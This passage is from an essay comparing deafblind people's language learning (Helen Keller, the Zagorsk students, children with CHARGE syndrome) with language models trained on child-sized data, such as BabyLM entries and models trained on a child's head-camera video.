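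Keller did a good deal of thinking in those five years. She pulled people to mean "come" and pushed them to mean "go". To ask for ice cream, she imitated working the freezer and shivered. When she wanted to hunt for guinea-fowl eggs with Martha Washington, the cook's daughter, she put her clenched hands on the ground, and Martha understood. At five she could pick out her own clothes from the clean laundry. She worked out what a key does and locked her mother in the pantry for three hours. She also noticed that other people talked with their mouths. She touched their lips, moved her own, and became furious when nothing happened. Keller was 22 when her autobiography was published, and she admitted in it that she found fact and fancy hard to tell apart in her earliest memories. But the life she describes is much like that of the home signers, who also managed practical life well with invented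 gestures.

Keller's teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in March 1887, when Keller was six. Sullivan had spent six months reading Howe's reports and talking with Bridgman, and she began with a method similar to Howe's, spelling the names of objects into Keller's hand. About a month later she changed her method after watching Keller's 15-month-old cousin, who obeyed commands such as "shut the door" but had never said any of the words. Sullivan decided to "talk into her hand as we talk into the baby's ears", in whole sentences, without waiting for Keller to learn each word. Two weeks later, she reported that Keller knew more than a hundred words. By July, according to McGill University, Keller could write a letter to a cousin without help.

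A hearing child usually takes months to get from the first word to the hundredth, while Keller took about seven weeks. But she was six and already knew about bread, hats, keys and going for walks. She mostly needed names for things she understood, much as the newly sighted children had to connect what they saw with what they already knew by touch.

Before she was ten, Keller wrote to the poet John Greenleaf Whittier about the flowers in her garden, which she could not see. Some people alleged that Sullivan had dictated such letters. The American Foundation for the Blind replies that Keller wrote just as fluently to Sullivan when the two were apart for a summer. Keller later learned to speak by feeling the positions of Sullivan's lips, tongue and throat, though strangers found her hard to follow. She became the first deafblind person to graduate from university and wrote many books.

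Keller and Bridgman lost their senses and began lessons at nearly the same ages, yet Keller's English became far better. The American Foundation for the Blind gives much of the credit to Sullivan's use of whole sentences. This is plausible because a child who gets only isolated words has no examples of grammar to learn from. But Keller also had a sense of smell and a teacher who stayed with her for decades. Keller said that she owed her success partly to advantages of birth and environment, and that the "power to rise is not within the reach of everyone".

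### How fast language travels by touch

A deafblind person can read fingerspelling by resting a hand on the speller's hand and feeling each letter as it forms. Reed, Delhorne and Durlach (1990), in *Study of the Tactual and Visual Reception of Fingerspelling*, found that experienced users read very accurately this way at two to six letters a second. At five letters a word, this is 24 to 72 words a minute. Deafblind people who know a sign language can also follow it by resting their hands on the signer's.

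Braille represents each letter by a pattern of raised dots, which the reader feels with a fingertip. Practised readers often manage around 100 words a minute, and they can read alone.

In Tadoma, a deafblind person reads speech by placing a hand over the speaker's face and neck to feel the movements of the lips and jaw, the puffs of air and the vibration of the voice. *Identification of Words and Phrases Through a Phonemic-Based Haptic Display* (Reed, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compiles measurements of all these methods except Braille. The last column below gives the share of key words that experienced users got right in conversational sentences.

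| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second | Key words understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerspelling by touch | 24–72 | 7.5 | 85–100% |
| Sign language by touch | not given | 12–14 | 60–90% |
| Tadoma | 60–80 | 12–14 | about 80% |
| Speech by ear | 160–200 | about 25 | not given |

The two figures for Tadoma don't agree well. *Optimum Information Transfer Rates for Communication through Haptic and Other Sensory Modalities* (Tan, Reed and Durlach, 2010) converts between the units by assuming four letters a word and 1.5 bits a letter, or six bits a word. At six bits a word, 60 to 80 words a minute is only 6 to 8 bits per second. The higher figure may describe the best users at their fastest, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

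Touch can carry language at a third to a half of the speed of hearing, which is close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister consider typical of everything people do deliberately. The skin takes in far less raw data than the eye, but the loss for conversation is much smaller.

Other people besides Keller have acquired good English this way. *The implications of the tadoma method of speechreading for spoken language processing* (Reed, 1996) summarised tests of experienced Tadoma users who became deafblind in early childhood, at around 18 months. Many listeners could understand their speech reasonably well, and their command of English compared favourably in many areas with that of hearing people. This is better evidence than a famous life story because researchers tested what these people knew. But they had mastered a difficult method, so they can't represent everyone who becomes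 deafblind at that age.

### An estimate of Keller's words

Nobody counted how many words Sullivan spelled into Keller's hand, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that Keller took in 80 words a minute, for four hours a day, over the ten years after Sullivan arrived:

80 words × 60 minutes × 4 hours × 365 days × 10 years ≈ 70 million words

Eighty words a minute is a high estimate for fingerspelling, since it comes to nearly seven letters a second. It is more reasonable as an average over spelling and reading, because Keller read a great deal. The low estimate in the table below is based on 40 words a minute for two hours a day. The last column shows the size of Llama 4 Scout's training corpus, 40 trillion tokens, divided by each person's total.

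| | Words | Tokens | Corpus divided by person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller, low estimate | 18 million | 23 million | 1,700,000 |
| Keller, main estimate | 70 million | 93 million | 430,000 |
| Hearing person by 18, at Patel's rate | 210 million | 280 million | 140,000 |

On the main estimate, Keller received a third as much language by age 17 as Patel's typical hearing person does by 18. Her total is well within the range of 30 million to 400 million words that Xie and Alanwar give for hearing people by age 20. The low estimate puts her below that range, with about as much language as a hearing child gets at home in five or six years. So she may have learned from unusually little language, but quite possibly did not. On either estimate, the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of times as much language as she received.

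At six bits a word, 70 million words carry about 50 megabytes of information, so an excellent education can evidently pass through a very narrow channel. But Keller also learned about the world by handling things all day, which the 50 megabytes leaves out. Sullivan spelled "hat" when there was a hat to fetch, whereas a language model trained only on text has no contact with the objects that words refer to.

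### The Zagorsk students

Four deafblind students, Yuri Lerner, Natalia Korneeva, Sergei Sirotkin and Alexander Suvorov, graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977. All four had been pupils at a home for deafblind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, where the psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov had directed the research. In *Awakening to Life* (1974), he wrote that observers describe untaught deafblind children as helpless and without human behaviour or thought.

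*The Meshcheryakov Experiment* (Bakhurst and Padden, 1991) describes how the teaching began with eating. The teacher put a spoonful of food in the child's mouth but didn't tip it out until the child took hold of the food with the upper lip. Later the teacher moved the child's hands through a whole task, such as dressing, and did less as the child did more. Once they shared the task, they had to coordinate, and shortened versions of the movements became gestures. Raising a cupped hand to the mouth, for example, meant "drink". The teacher began replacing gestures with fingerspelled Russian words only after this. Howe had described Bridgman's mind as asleep until language woke it, an idea Meshcheryakov rejected.

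His friend Evald Ilyenkov, a Marxist philosopher, went further, claiming that such a child starts with no mind, that teachers have to build one, and that the four students proved it. If he were right, it would be extremely strong evidence that teaching can replace both sensory data and inborn priors.

The students' medical histories don't support it. The ages below come from *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist* (Sorokin, Darinskaia and colleagues, 2024), a Russian article in memory of Suvorov.

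| Student | Sight | Hearing | Age on entering the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner | Lost at 4 | Lost at 7 | 17 |
| Korneeva | Impaired after an illness at 2½ | Began to fail after 11 | 13 |
| Sirotkin | Lost at 5 | Hard of hearing from birth | 14 |
| Suvorov | Poor by 4 | Poor by 9 | About 11 |

None of the four students was deafblind before the age of five, and Korneeva could hear until she was 11. The philosopher David Dubrovsky, an old opponent of Ilyenkov, learned this from one of their teachers and began to say so in lectures. The university's Communist Party committee called him in for it. The objection became fully public at a 1988 conference, where Sirotkin, one of the four, gave the main paper with a colleague. Dubrovsky (2018), in *The Phenomenon of Deafblindness*, adds that two of the students kept some sight and the other two some hearing, and that Suvorov could cross Moscow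 alone on public transport. He calls the affair a falsification.

This seems fair to Ilyenkov's public claims but less fair to Meshcheryakov, who never hid the students' histories, as Sorokin and colleagues point out. Bakhurst and Padden also defend Ilyenkov up to a point. They argue that no Soviet publication of the 1970s would have carried an article on the subject that didn't boast about Soviet science, and Ilyenkov was trying to win support for the work. They add that his argument would have failed even if the students had been deafblind from birth. Someone who believes in inborn mental abilities could reply that the students had these abilities all along, and that teaching gave the abilities something to work on.

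Suvorov (2015), in *Lessons of the Zagorsk Experiment*, described himself as a blind man with intact speech who went deaf late. He still agreed with Ilyenkov that nothing in the human mind is inborn. His own history can't settle that, because by nine he had heard several years of ordinary Russian, so his early exposure to language was closer to a blind child's than a deafblind child's. He and the others show that a person who already has a language can complete a university education by touch, with a little help from any remaining sight or hearing.

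### The pupils nobody has heard of

Keller is famous because she succeeded, but many others with similar losses did not. Perkins, Howe's school, educated 18 deafblind children in its first hundred years, with very mixed results. Thomas Stringer arrived at four and stayed for 20 years. He became a first-class woodworker, but his academic progress was modest.

Meshcheryakov recorded the case of Seryozha, a boy who developed normally until encephalitis damaged his hearing and sight at two years and four months. He was older than Keller had been when she fell ill, and he kept some sight. He came to Zagorsk at 11 with only a handful of written words. In his second year there he wrote: "I goes quickly. Many people. Flags out. Sun. Spring warm." By his fifth year he could describe a skiing trip in short sentences, though he still left out words and made grammatical mistakes. Keller had gone well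 beyond this within three years of meeting Sullivan, so it would be misleading to treat her as typical. Seryozha's case doesn't show that missing data held him back, because encephalitis can injure the brain as well as the senses, and he had spent his first school years in a class for deaf children where he couldn't see the board.

Suvorov thought that many deafblind pupils end up with a very limited grasp of human culture, and blamed isolation. He said they talk almost only to their teachers and forget things when they go home to families who don't practise with them. If he was right, a lack of conversation holds these children back more than the lack of sight and hearing does.

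### What the first 19 months could have supplied

By the time of her illness, Keller had been awake for about 23 million seconds, assuming 11 hours a day. At 10 million bits per second, her eyes had sent her brain about 29 terabytes. That is about a tenth of what a sighted child receives by age 12, and slightly more than a deafblind child would receive by that age through all the remaining senses, according to Zimmermann's figures. The useful amount was smaller, because babies see poorly at first. She had also heard about five million words, assuming a few million a year.

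Keller's 19 months of sight and hearing might have mattered a great deal. In that time a child learns that things fall, that people look at what they want, and that words refer to things. If a child learns less from each further terabyte, the first tenth of the data could matter more than the rest combined. Keller's life is good evidence that a person can do without the other nine tenths, but it is not evidence that she could have done without the first.

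Specialists have disagreed about how much of this early learning survives. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that even a short period of normal development can leave a child with an important reserve. Meshcheryakov followed Vygotsky's ideas, but thought that a child who becomes deafblind early falls back to the same starting point as one born deafblind. Keller's memories fit Vygotsky's view better. Besides "wah-wah", she kept the habit of waving when guests left, and thought she dimly remembered what it meant.

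Early months of sight and hearing may have helped Keller, but they don't guarantee a good outcome. A Zagorsk pupil called Oleg lost his hearing and speech at 19 months, the same age as Keller, and his sight four months later. Surgeons partly restored his sight when he was three and four. Yet when he came to the home at six, he used no signs and led adults by the hand to whatever he wanted. His illness was meningoencephalitis, so brain damage is again a likely reason.

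Julia Brace, whom Howe had observed before he met Bridgman, could see and hear until she was four, and must have been talking in sentences by then. But she was 18 when she entered a school for the deaf in Connecticut, and her teachers managed to teach her little beyond the simplest self-care. The American Foundation for the Blind suggests that she started too late. If so, four years of sight and hearing, more than twice what Keller had, did not make up for 14 years without teaching.

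## People born deafblind

People born deafblind did not have the 19 months of sight and hearing that Helen Keller had before her illness. By Zimmermann's figures, a person with neither sense receives about a tenth of the usual sensory data. If such people reached ordinary general intelligence, they would be the best human evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on the volume of sensory data. Many people born deafblind don't appear to reach it, but nearly all have some sight or hearing, most have other disabilities, few get full access to a language, and psychologists have no good intelligence test for them. It is therefore hard to draw conclusions from their successes or difficulties.

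### Definition and causes

The Nordic definition of deafblindness is functional rather than medical, and counts a person as deafblind if neither sense can fully make up for the loss of the other. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* (Costain and Rose, 2026) calls deafblindness congenital if it appears by the end of the first year and keeps language from getting started. *A Piagetian lens on cognitive development of children and youths* (Tosolini, Damen and colleagues) includes losses up to the age of two, which would make Keller a congenital case. A study of "congenital" deafblindness may therefore include children who could once see and hear.

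The causes of congenital deafblindness have changed over time. In *Prevalence and Aetiology of Congenitally Deafblind People in Denmark*, the most common cause among adults was rubella, which a mother can pass to her baby during pregnancy. The most common cause among children was CHARGE syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the eyes, ears, heart and growth. The National Center on Deafblindness's *2023 National Deafblind Child Count Report* (2025) covers 10,692 American children and young people, some of whom became deafblind after birth. It lists 1,061 with CHARGE, 882 with complications of premature birth, 313 with cytomegalovirus (another infection that can pass to a baby in the womb) and only 29 with congenital rubella.

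Only about 1% of the American group had both total blindness and profound hearing loss. The others had some sight or less severe hearing loss, and even a little sight could add a lot of data. If a child's remaining sight delivered a tenth of the normal data from the optic nerves, it would supply about as much as Zimmermann estimated for the whole skin. The child's total would then be 19% of the usual amount instead of 10%.

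In the same count, 79% of the children had at least one other disability, and 40% had four or more. According to the summary, 72% had cognitive impairment, though the state-by-state figures add up to 63%. About 30% had brain-related visual impairment, so for these children, at least, a shortage of data is not the only problem.

CHARGE has similar complications. Most cases come from mutations in the gene CHD7, which helps control the activity of other genes as the embryo develops, including in the brain. *Epigenetics of cognition and behavior* cites one series of seven patients with IQs from 54 to 92, and a study of 50 in which nearly half scored below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Brain malformations, an unusually small head and low vision all predicted poorer intellectual functioning. Low vision could predict this because it reduces the data a person receives, or because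 it is a sign that the mutation did more damage.

### The problem of testing

Standard intelligence tests present nearly everything through sight or hearing. *Cognitive Assessment of Children Who Are Deafblind* (Nicholas, 2020) reports that no valid test has norms for deafblind children. Norms come from testing a large sample of comparable children, and deafblind children are too few and too different from one another to form such a sample.

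A psychologist can adapt an existing test. Nicholas distinguishes accommodations, such as larger print, which make a task easier to perceive or answer, from modifications, which change the task itself. Replacing pictures with raised shapes is a modification, and the published norms may no longer apply. Some changes are hard to classify. Repeating spoken digits tests auditory memory, but if the examiner signs the digits, the task tests visual memory. A vocabulary question can also become easier or harder when translated.

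An examiner who doesn't know a deafblind child may also miss correct answers, because some of these children communicate by small movements that only a parent or teacher recognises. But a helper who knows the child might see an answer in a movement that meant nothing. Nicholas concludes that a score can underestimate or overestimate a child's ability.

### Fifteen Norwegian children with CHARGE

People who work with deafblind children commonly believe that the children have abilities others fail to notice. The Nordic Welfare Centre's *Revealing hidden potentials* (2020), a book on assessment, is based on this idea. In *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness*, Skei, Skei and colleagues (2024) tested the stronger claim that deafblind people have the same cognitive potential as everyone else. They wrote that this assumption had previously lacked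 empirical support.

The sample came from a survey of 35 people, nearly everyone in Norway known to have CHARGE. Fifteen of them, aged 7 to 16, were the right age for the WISC-V, the Wechsler test for children. About half of the 15 were deafblind. (The paper gives the number as seven in one place and eight in another.) Seven of the 15 had severe visual impairment, and seven had severe or profound hearing loss. Four used sign language, and the rest used speech supported by signs.

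The children first took seven subtests under the standard rules, and the examiner stopped each one when the child had failed enough items. The examiner then returned to the last three failed items and continued from there with adaptations, including larger print, stronger contrast, signs the child could see or feel, other ways of answering and no time limits. For the signing children, "What is the similarity between Red and Green?" became "Red! Green! Similar, how?" Most children needed four or five days to finish because they tired quickly.

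The average score for all 15 children rose from 78.5 under the standard rules to 87.5 with adaptations. The deafblind children scored significantly lower than the others under the standard rules, but they gained more from the adaptations and ended with about the same score as the others, around 84. Two deafblind children who had scored at the bottom of the scale got measurable results with the adaptations. The largest gains came on two kinds of visual reasoning puzzle and on a symbol-copying task. The adaptations made little difference to scores for building patterns from blocks or saying what two things have in common.

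This design is in one respect better than comparing deafblind children with the general population. All the children had the same syndrome, so the syndrome itself would be less likely to explain a gap between the groups. Skei and colleagues conclude that the results support equal potential, but the evidence is weak.

The second stage could only add to a child's score. Children who see and hear normally would probably also score higher if they could retry failed items without a time limit, but the children used to set the norms did not get a second try. Skei and colleagues did not give the second stage to a group without CHARGE. Symbol copying is a speed test, so removing the time limit changes what it measures. Skei and colleagues say the adaptations also made the work harder in some ways, since a child with tunnel vision takes longer to search an enlarged page. They accept that the adapted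 scores can't be used to diagnose intellectual disability.

The groups were also so small (seven and eight children), and their scores so spread out, that equal averages are compatible with a true difference of about 25 points in either direction. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Two groups that both average 84 can't produce an overall average of 87.5. Skei and colleagues report that the lowest scorers gained most, which would normally narrow the spread of scores, yet the standard deviation grew from 17.4 to 22.8.

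Even if the groups really were equal, the deafblind children only matched other children with CHARGE. About six in seven children in the general population score above 84. The study gives good reason to think a standard test underestimates deafblind children, but it doesn't show that they do as well as children without the syndrome. It also doesn't show how children with neither sight nor hearing would do, since most of the children had some sight or hearing.

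### How people born deafblind fare

*Mental and behavioural disorders among people with congenital deafblindness* (Dammeyer, 2011) found that 74% of the 95 adults studied had a psychiatric or behavioural diagnosis. Intellectual disability was the most common, at 34%, and 13% had psychosis. Clinicians find it hard to diagnose or rule out intellectual disability in this group, so some of the other two thirds may also have had it. *Sexuality and Congenital Deafblindness* reports that many adults born deafblind communicate without words or signs, and that most need care around the clock.

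Few children born deafblind acquire much language. In *Communicative profile of children with congenital deafblindness*, Dammeyer and Larsen examined 71 children aged 3 to 18. Fewer than a fifth used abstract symbols, which include words and formal signs.

Tosolini and colleagues searched for everything published in English on how thinking develops in children born deafblind, and organised it by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development. They screened 1,647 articles, followed up references, and included 13 publications. Most of the examples were of skills that Piaget placed in the first two years of life. One boy aged between one and two felt his father's beard, then his uncle's, then his own cheek. A five-year-old girl tried to restart a vibrating toy with her hands and face, discovered that she could push the button with her tongue, and used her tongue again after a break. For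 the stage that usually begins at about seven, the researchers found one child who applied knowledge of old toys to new ones. They found no descriptions of the abstract reasoning that Piaget expected from about the age of 12.

This doesn't rule out that some people born deafblind reason abstractly. None of the 13 publications was designed to describe Piaget's stages, and none recorded when a child acquired a skill. Tosolini and colleagues also could not obtain 32 older works. Still, the literature gives very little support to the confident statements in debates about AI. Byrnes's view of deafblind people fits Keller and the Zagorsk graduates, but it goes well beyond the evidence as a general description of people born deafblind.

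Haben Girma, who in 2013 became the first deafblind graduate of Harvard Law School, had limited sight and hearing as a child and lost more of both as she grew up. Her case shows that a person can reach the highest levels of education without ever having had normal sight or hearing. But she could hear some speech when she was learning to talk, so her case does not show what a person can achieve with no sight or hearing from birth.

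People with Usher syndrome, another comparison group, are typically born deaf or hard of hearing and gradually lose their sight in later childhood or adulthood. Dammeyer (2012), in *Children with Usher syndrome*, found intellectual disability in 4 of 26 children, or 15%, less than half the rate among the adults born deafblind. A lower rate would be expected if early sight matters. But it could also come from a healthier brain, since Usher syndrome mainly affects the ears and eyes, or from better access to language, since a deaf child who can see can learn a sign language.

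### Language by touch

Most people born deafblind suffer language deprivation, think Costain and Rose, who work with them as consultants. Their teachers and carers may know some signs but use them inconsistently, mixed with objects, pictures and electronic aids. Signing into a child's hands doesn't fully solve the problem, because sign languages evolved for people who can see. For instance, a signer may refer to someone by pointing to an empty spot in the air, which a deafblind child can't easily locate.

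Protactile, a language that arose among deafblind people in Seattle in 2007, avoids this by placing signs on the listener's body. The listener also takes part, for example by offering a hand or arm on which the speaker can show how objects are arranged. *From Contact to Conversation* describes how protactile began among deafblind people who, at meetings, had nearly always communicated through interpreters, even with each other. All the participants in *The Grammatical Incorporation of Demonstratives in an Emerging Tactile Language*, a study of protactile grammar, had been fluent in American Sign Language before they became deafblind, so the study does not show that a child can learn a first language this way from birth.

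Researchers have only begun to try protactile communication with children. Costain and Rose describe one project with two deafblind toddlers at home and a case study of another child. In the case study, the adult and child explored an object with their hands together, and the adult then described it on the child's arm and named it. Costain and Rose also reanalyse two examples from their own earlier practice and argue that protactile principles would help. None of this work yet shows how far a group of deafblind children would get if they grew up among fluent protactile users from infancy, as deaf children of deaf parents grow up with signing.

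### Data, language or brain damage

Poor outcomes among people born deafblind could come from a lack of sensory data, a lack of accessible language, damage to the brain, or some combination. Brain damage certainly contributes, given how common brain-related visual impairment was among the American children.

A lack of language probably explains part of the rest, but it would not by itself explain why so many adults need constant care. Deaf home signers in Nicaragua had no conventional language, yet they held jobs and handled money. But they could watch other people do these things, so a lack of language may do more harm when a person also can't see.

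Low vision predicts poorer intellectual functioning in CHARGE syndrome, but Costain and Rose report that the few surveys of people born deafblind have found no link between the severity of sensory loss and the degree of cognitive or communicative delay. If a lack of sensory data were the main cause of these delays, children with more remaining sight and hearing should do better. But small surveys with unsuitable tests could easily miss such a link.

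Cochlear implants can't separate these explanations, even when they work well, because the partial hearing they provide brings both data and language. *Congenitally Deafblind Children and Cochlear Implants* followed five children who received implants between the ages of two and four. The children became more attentive and emotionally responsive, and used objects more with adults, but the best outcome was better communication rather than spoken language. This may be because the implants came too late or because the children had brain damage.

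Researchers could learn more by comparing deafblind children who had fluent tactile language from infancy with those who didn't, matching them for cause of deafblindness, brain scans and remaining senses. If the children with early language did much better, language would be the likely reason. To test the effect of sensory data, researchers would need children with equally good access to language and no sign of brain damage, but very different amounts of sight and hearing. If those with almost no sight or hearing fell well behind on tests designed for touch, a lack of sensory data would be the best explanation. If they kept up, premise 2 of the argument from missing senses would finally have support from people who never had the data.

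There may be too few such children for a study of this kind. About 1% of the children in the American count, or roughly 100, were totally blind and profoundly deaf. If 21% of those had no other disability, as in the whole group, there would be about 20 in the country, ranging in age from infancy to early adulthood. Some of them would have lost their sight or hearing after birth.

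## Machines trained on a child's share of data

Researchers can train a machine without images or with less text, which makes machine experiments a controlled version of the human cases. But a machine lacks a child's brain and body. If it does badly on a child's amount of data, the cause may be the amount of data, the kind of data or the learning algorithm.

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, applies this idea to text. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). The larger limit is close to the 110 million words a hearing child has heard by age 12. Llama 4 Scout's training corpus is about 300,000 times as large. A model may go through its text up to ten times (BabyLM, 2026), so it can read up to a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*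 (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection for the Strict track has 29 million words of talk with young children. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation.

### Grammar and knowledge of the world

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score close to 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and 86% for one trained on 100 million. Both models used GPT-BERT, the design that won in 2024.

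Training on far more text seems to improve scores on this test only a little. Charpentier and colleagues found that some Strict-track models do about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that was trained on trillions of words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English result by May, a little lower than GPT-BERT's 86%. One possible reason is that the 2024 rules did not limit how many times a model could train on the same text.

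BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, and models do much worse on some rarer ones. English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question by moving the second "is", not the first, to the front. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 10 million words score 65% on a test of constructions like this and hardly beat guessing when they have to form questions. Training on 50 million words doesn't help with questions. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and handle grammar much as adults do.

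Knowledge of the world is weaker still. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) compare GPT-2, a standard model, with their best entry, which ranked sixth of 55 in the Strict track. Both models trained on 100 million words. The scores for guessing come from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

| What the test asks | Guessing | GPT-2 | Best entry by Brasoveanu and colleagues |
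|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is grammatical? | 50 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| Which statement fits the situation described? | 50 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Does a new kind of thing share the properties of its category? | 50 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| What is in each box after several moves? | 20 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| Which everyday physical action would work? | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |

The 59.5 in the second row was the highest score of any Strict entry at the time. On the last two tests, these models do no better than guessing, or only barely better.

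Helen Keller had received perhaps 70 million words by the age of 17, fewer than a Strict model gets, and she could easily have kept track of an object moved from box to box. So a learner can do this task with that many words, but Keller also had a human brain and years of handling things. We can't tell from the BabyLM scores which of these the models need more, or whether a better algorithm could do without either.

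### Which methods help

The most successful entries change what the model has to predict or how the network is built. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word, as ordinary language models are, and to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the Strict-Small track was trained with difficult words hidden more often than easy ones, and scored 58.3 against 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the Strict track, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, which scored 63.0 against 58.4 for the best new entry.

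How a program cuts words into tokens also matters. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* describes a version of GPT-2 that learns where to make the cuts, which raises its grammar score from 74.7% to 78.2%. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team trained its model to predict both text and pronunciation, which Chinese characters show only in part.

Imitating a child's experience has been less successful. Many entrants have sorted their text from simple to complex. Order mattered for Vogelsang's image networks, but Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sorting text. The kind of text also seems to matter little. Models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children got the same grammar score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that language models and children learn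 in different ways.

The 2025 contest also let models learn from feedback, a little like the regular conversation that helped Jim, the boy who had learned English mainly from television. The winning model wrote story endings, which a larger Llama model graded for coherence, readability and creativity. It scored 54.4 on language tasks, barely above the organisers' own model, which scored 54.1. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that such feedback is not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. But a grade for a story gives a model much less than a child gets from an adult who talks about whatever the child is looking at.

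### Adding images

So far, images have not helped BabyLM models with language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry combining images and text beat the organisers' image models. The 2025 image track attracted one entry, which did worse than the organisers' models on both language and vision. The organisers' best image model scored 55.8 on language tasks, about the same as a text-only GPT-2 (55.4) and well below GPT-BERT. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that models trained on images and text do worse on tests of language alone. It proposed blending their parameters with those of a text-only model as a remedy.

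These comparisons put models trained with images at something of a disadvantage. Every model gets 100 million words, but in the standard image collection half of those words are captions, which leaves less room for conversations and stories. Entrants also had to use image data that another program had already processed, and Charpentier and colleagues accept that this may have held entrants back. In 2026 the organisers dropped the separate image track and allowed images in the main tracks.

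An experiment by Xie and Alanwar suggests another reason why images might add little. They trained a robot-control model on scenes in which a visual tag and a written instruction both always showed which task to do. The model never learned to use the tag, because the instruction was enough. Similarly, if a model can predict most of a text from the words before it, training does little to teach it to use the accompanying picture.

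Measuring what images contribute is harder in very large models. Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Visual General Intelligence*, point out that GPT-3 acquired broad abilities without images, sound or a body. They say that when a model combines images and text, it is still difficult to tell which abilities come from visual experience and which from the language model. One contributor, Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, expects video to do for vision what text did for language. He cites Veo 3, a video generator that can trace the edges of objects and solve simple mazes without training for those tasks. But these are visual tasks, so they aren't evidence that video improves reasoning in text.

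The lack of a clear benefit from images fits with the ordinary verbal reasoning of people born blind. However, the results would look much the same if images could help and current programs were bad at learning from them.

### Video from a child's point of view

Some researchers have trained models on what a child saw and heard. Their main source is SAYCam, a set of recordings from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) puts the total at 472 hours, including 194 from a child known as S.

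Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published the best-known result in *Science* in 2024. They trained a network on 61 hours of S's video, paired with transcripts of the speech in it. The network learned to match each utterance to the frames that accompanied it. The training data did not label which object a word referred to. In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with captions, scored about 67%.

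The test behind these figures was narrow. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the labelled pictures all come from S's own recordings and cover only 26 categories. The network therefore had to recognise the kinds of things S saw at home, which gave it an advantage over CLIP.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and trained separate networks for each of the three children. Each network learned to link some words to objects, so the earlier result was not unique to S.

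Much of the footage is of little use for learning words, partly because toddlers often hear about things that are in another room or happened yesterday. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used only clips with understandable speech that had some relation to what was in view, which left 138 of 478 hours.

Learning how objects behave appears harder than learning nouns. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tested models on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. A model that has learned some physics should make larger prediction errors on the impossible one. The models included V-JEPA, a video version of LeCun's JEPA. Training on the children's video brought little improvement, and the paper argues that visual data alone may not be enough.

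This is only weak evidence against LeCun, because the models had so little video. S was awake for about 8,000 hours during the two years of recording, so 194 hours is about 2% of what S saw. It is also about a thirtieth of the time Keller could see before her illness. The word-learning result is more informative because it is positive. It shows that a general learning method, with no built-in knowledge of language or objects, can pick up the meanings of some common nouns from a tiny part of one child's experience.

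### What text teaches about sights and sounds

A model trained only on text receives no colours or sounds as input, but its training text contains many descriptions of them. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate how similar two colours were, giving the colours as computer codes, and did the same for tones, tastes and other sensations described in words or numbers. The models' ratings correlated with people's for all six types of sensation. The colour ratings also reproduced the colour wheel, in which red shades through purple into blue. GPT-4, which had also been trained on images, was not consistently better at the visual questions.

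Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) found clearer limits when they asked several models to rate about 4,400 words and compared the ratings with people's. The models agreed well with people on ratings such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing something is. They agreed less well on how strongly people experience it through each sense, and least well on which parts of the body people use to act on it. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on the visual ratings, though they also differed from the text-only models in other ways.

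Language models may also miss fine distinctions. Xie and Alanwar cite work showing that these models group things into much the same categories as people do, but lose distinctions that people make within a category. They see this as a general limit of text, which contains the relations between concepts but not the sensations behind them. By this account, a model can learn that scarlet is closer to crimson than to pink without having anything like the experience of red.

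People born blind know less about animals' colours than about their shape or size. But the models in Marjieh's study did well on colour, presumably because their training text contained far more about it than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

The difference on movement matters more. Acting with the body was the models' weakest area, while a blind person has touch, movement and balance from birth. A blind child is therefore a poor comparison for a text-only model, as the sceptic objected in one forum exchange. Text-only models reach a high level without any senses, but they need trillions of words, so their success isn't evidence that a child could manage without touch on as few words as children get.

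### Removing the picture at test time

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about images and short videos that most adults can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stops running after a bus. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the pictures and 6.6% without them. Without the pictures, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and the questions it answered correctly once or twice mostly had two possible answers.

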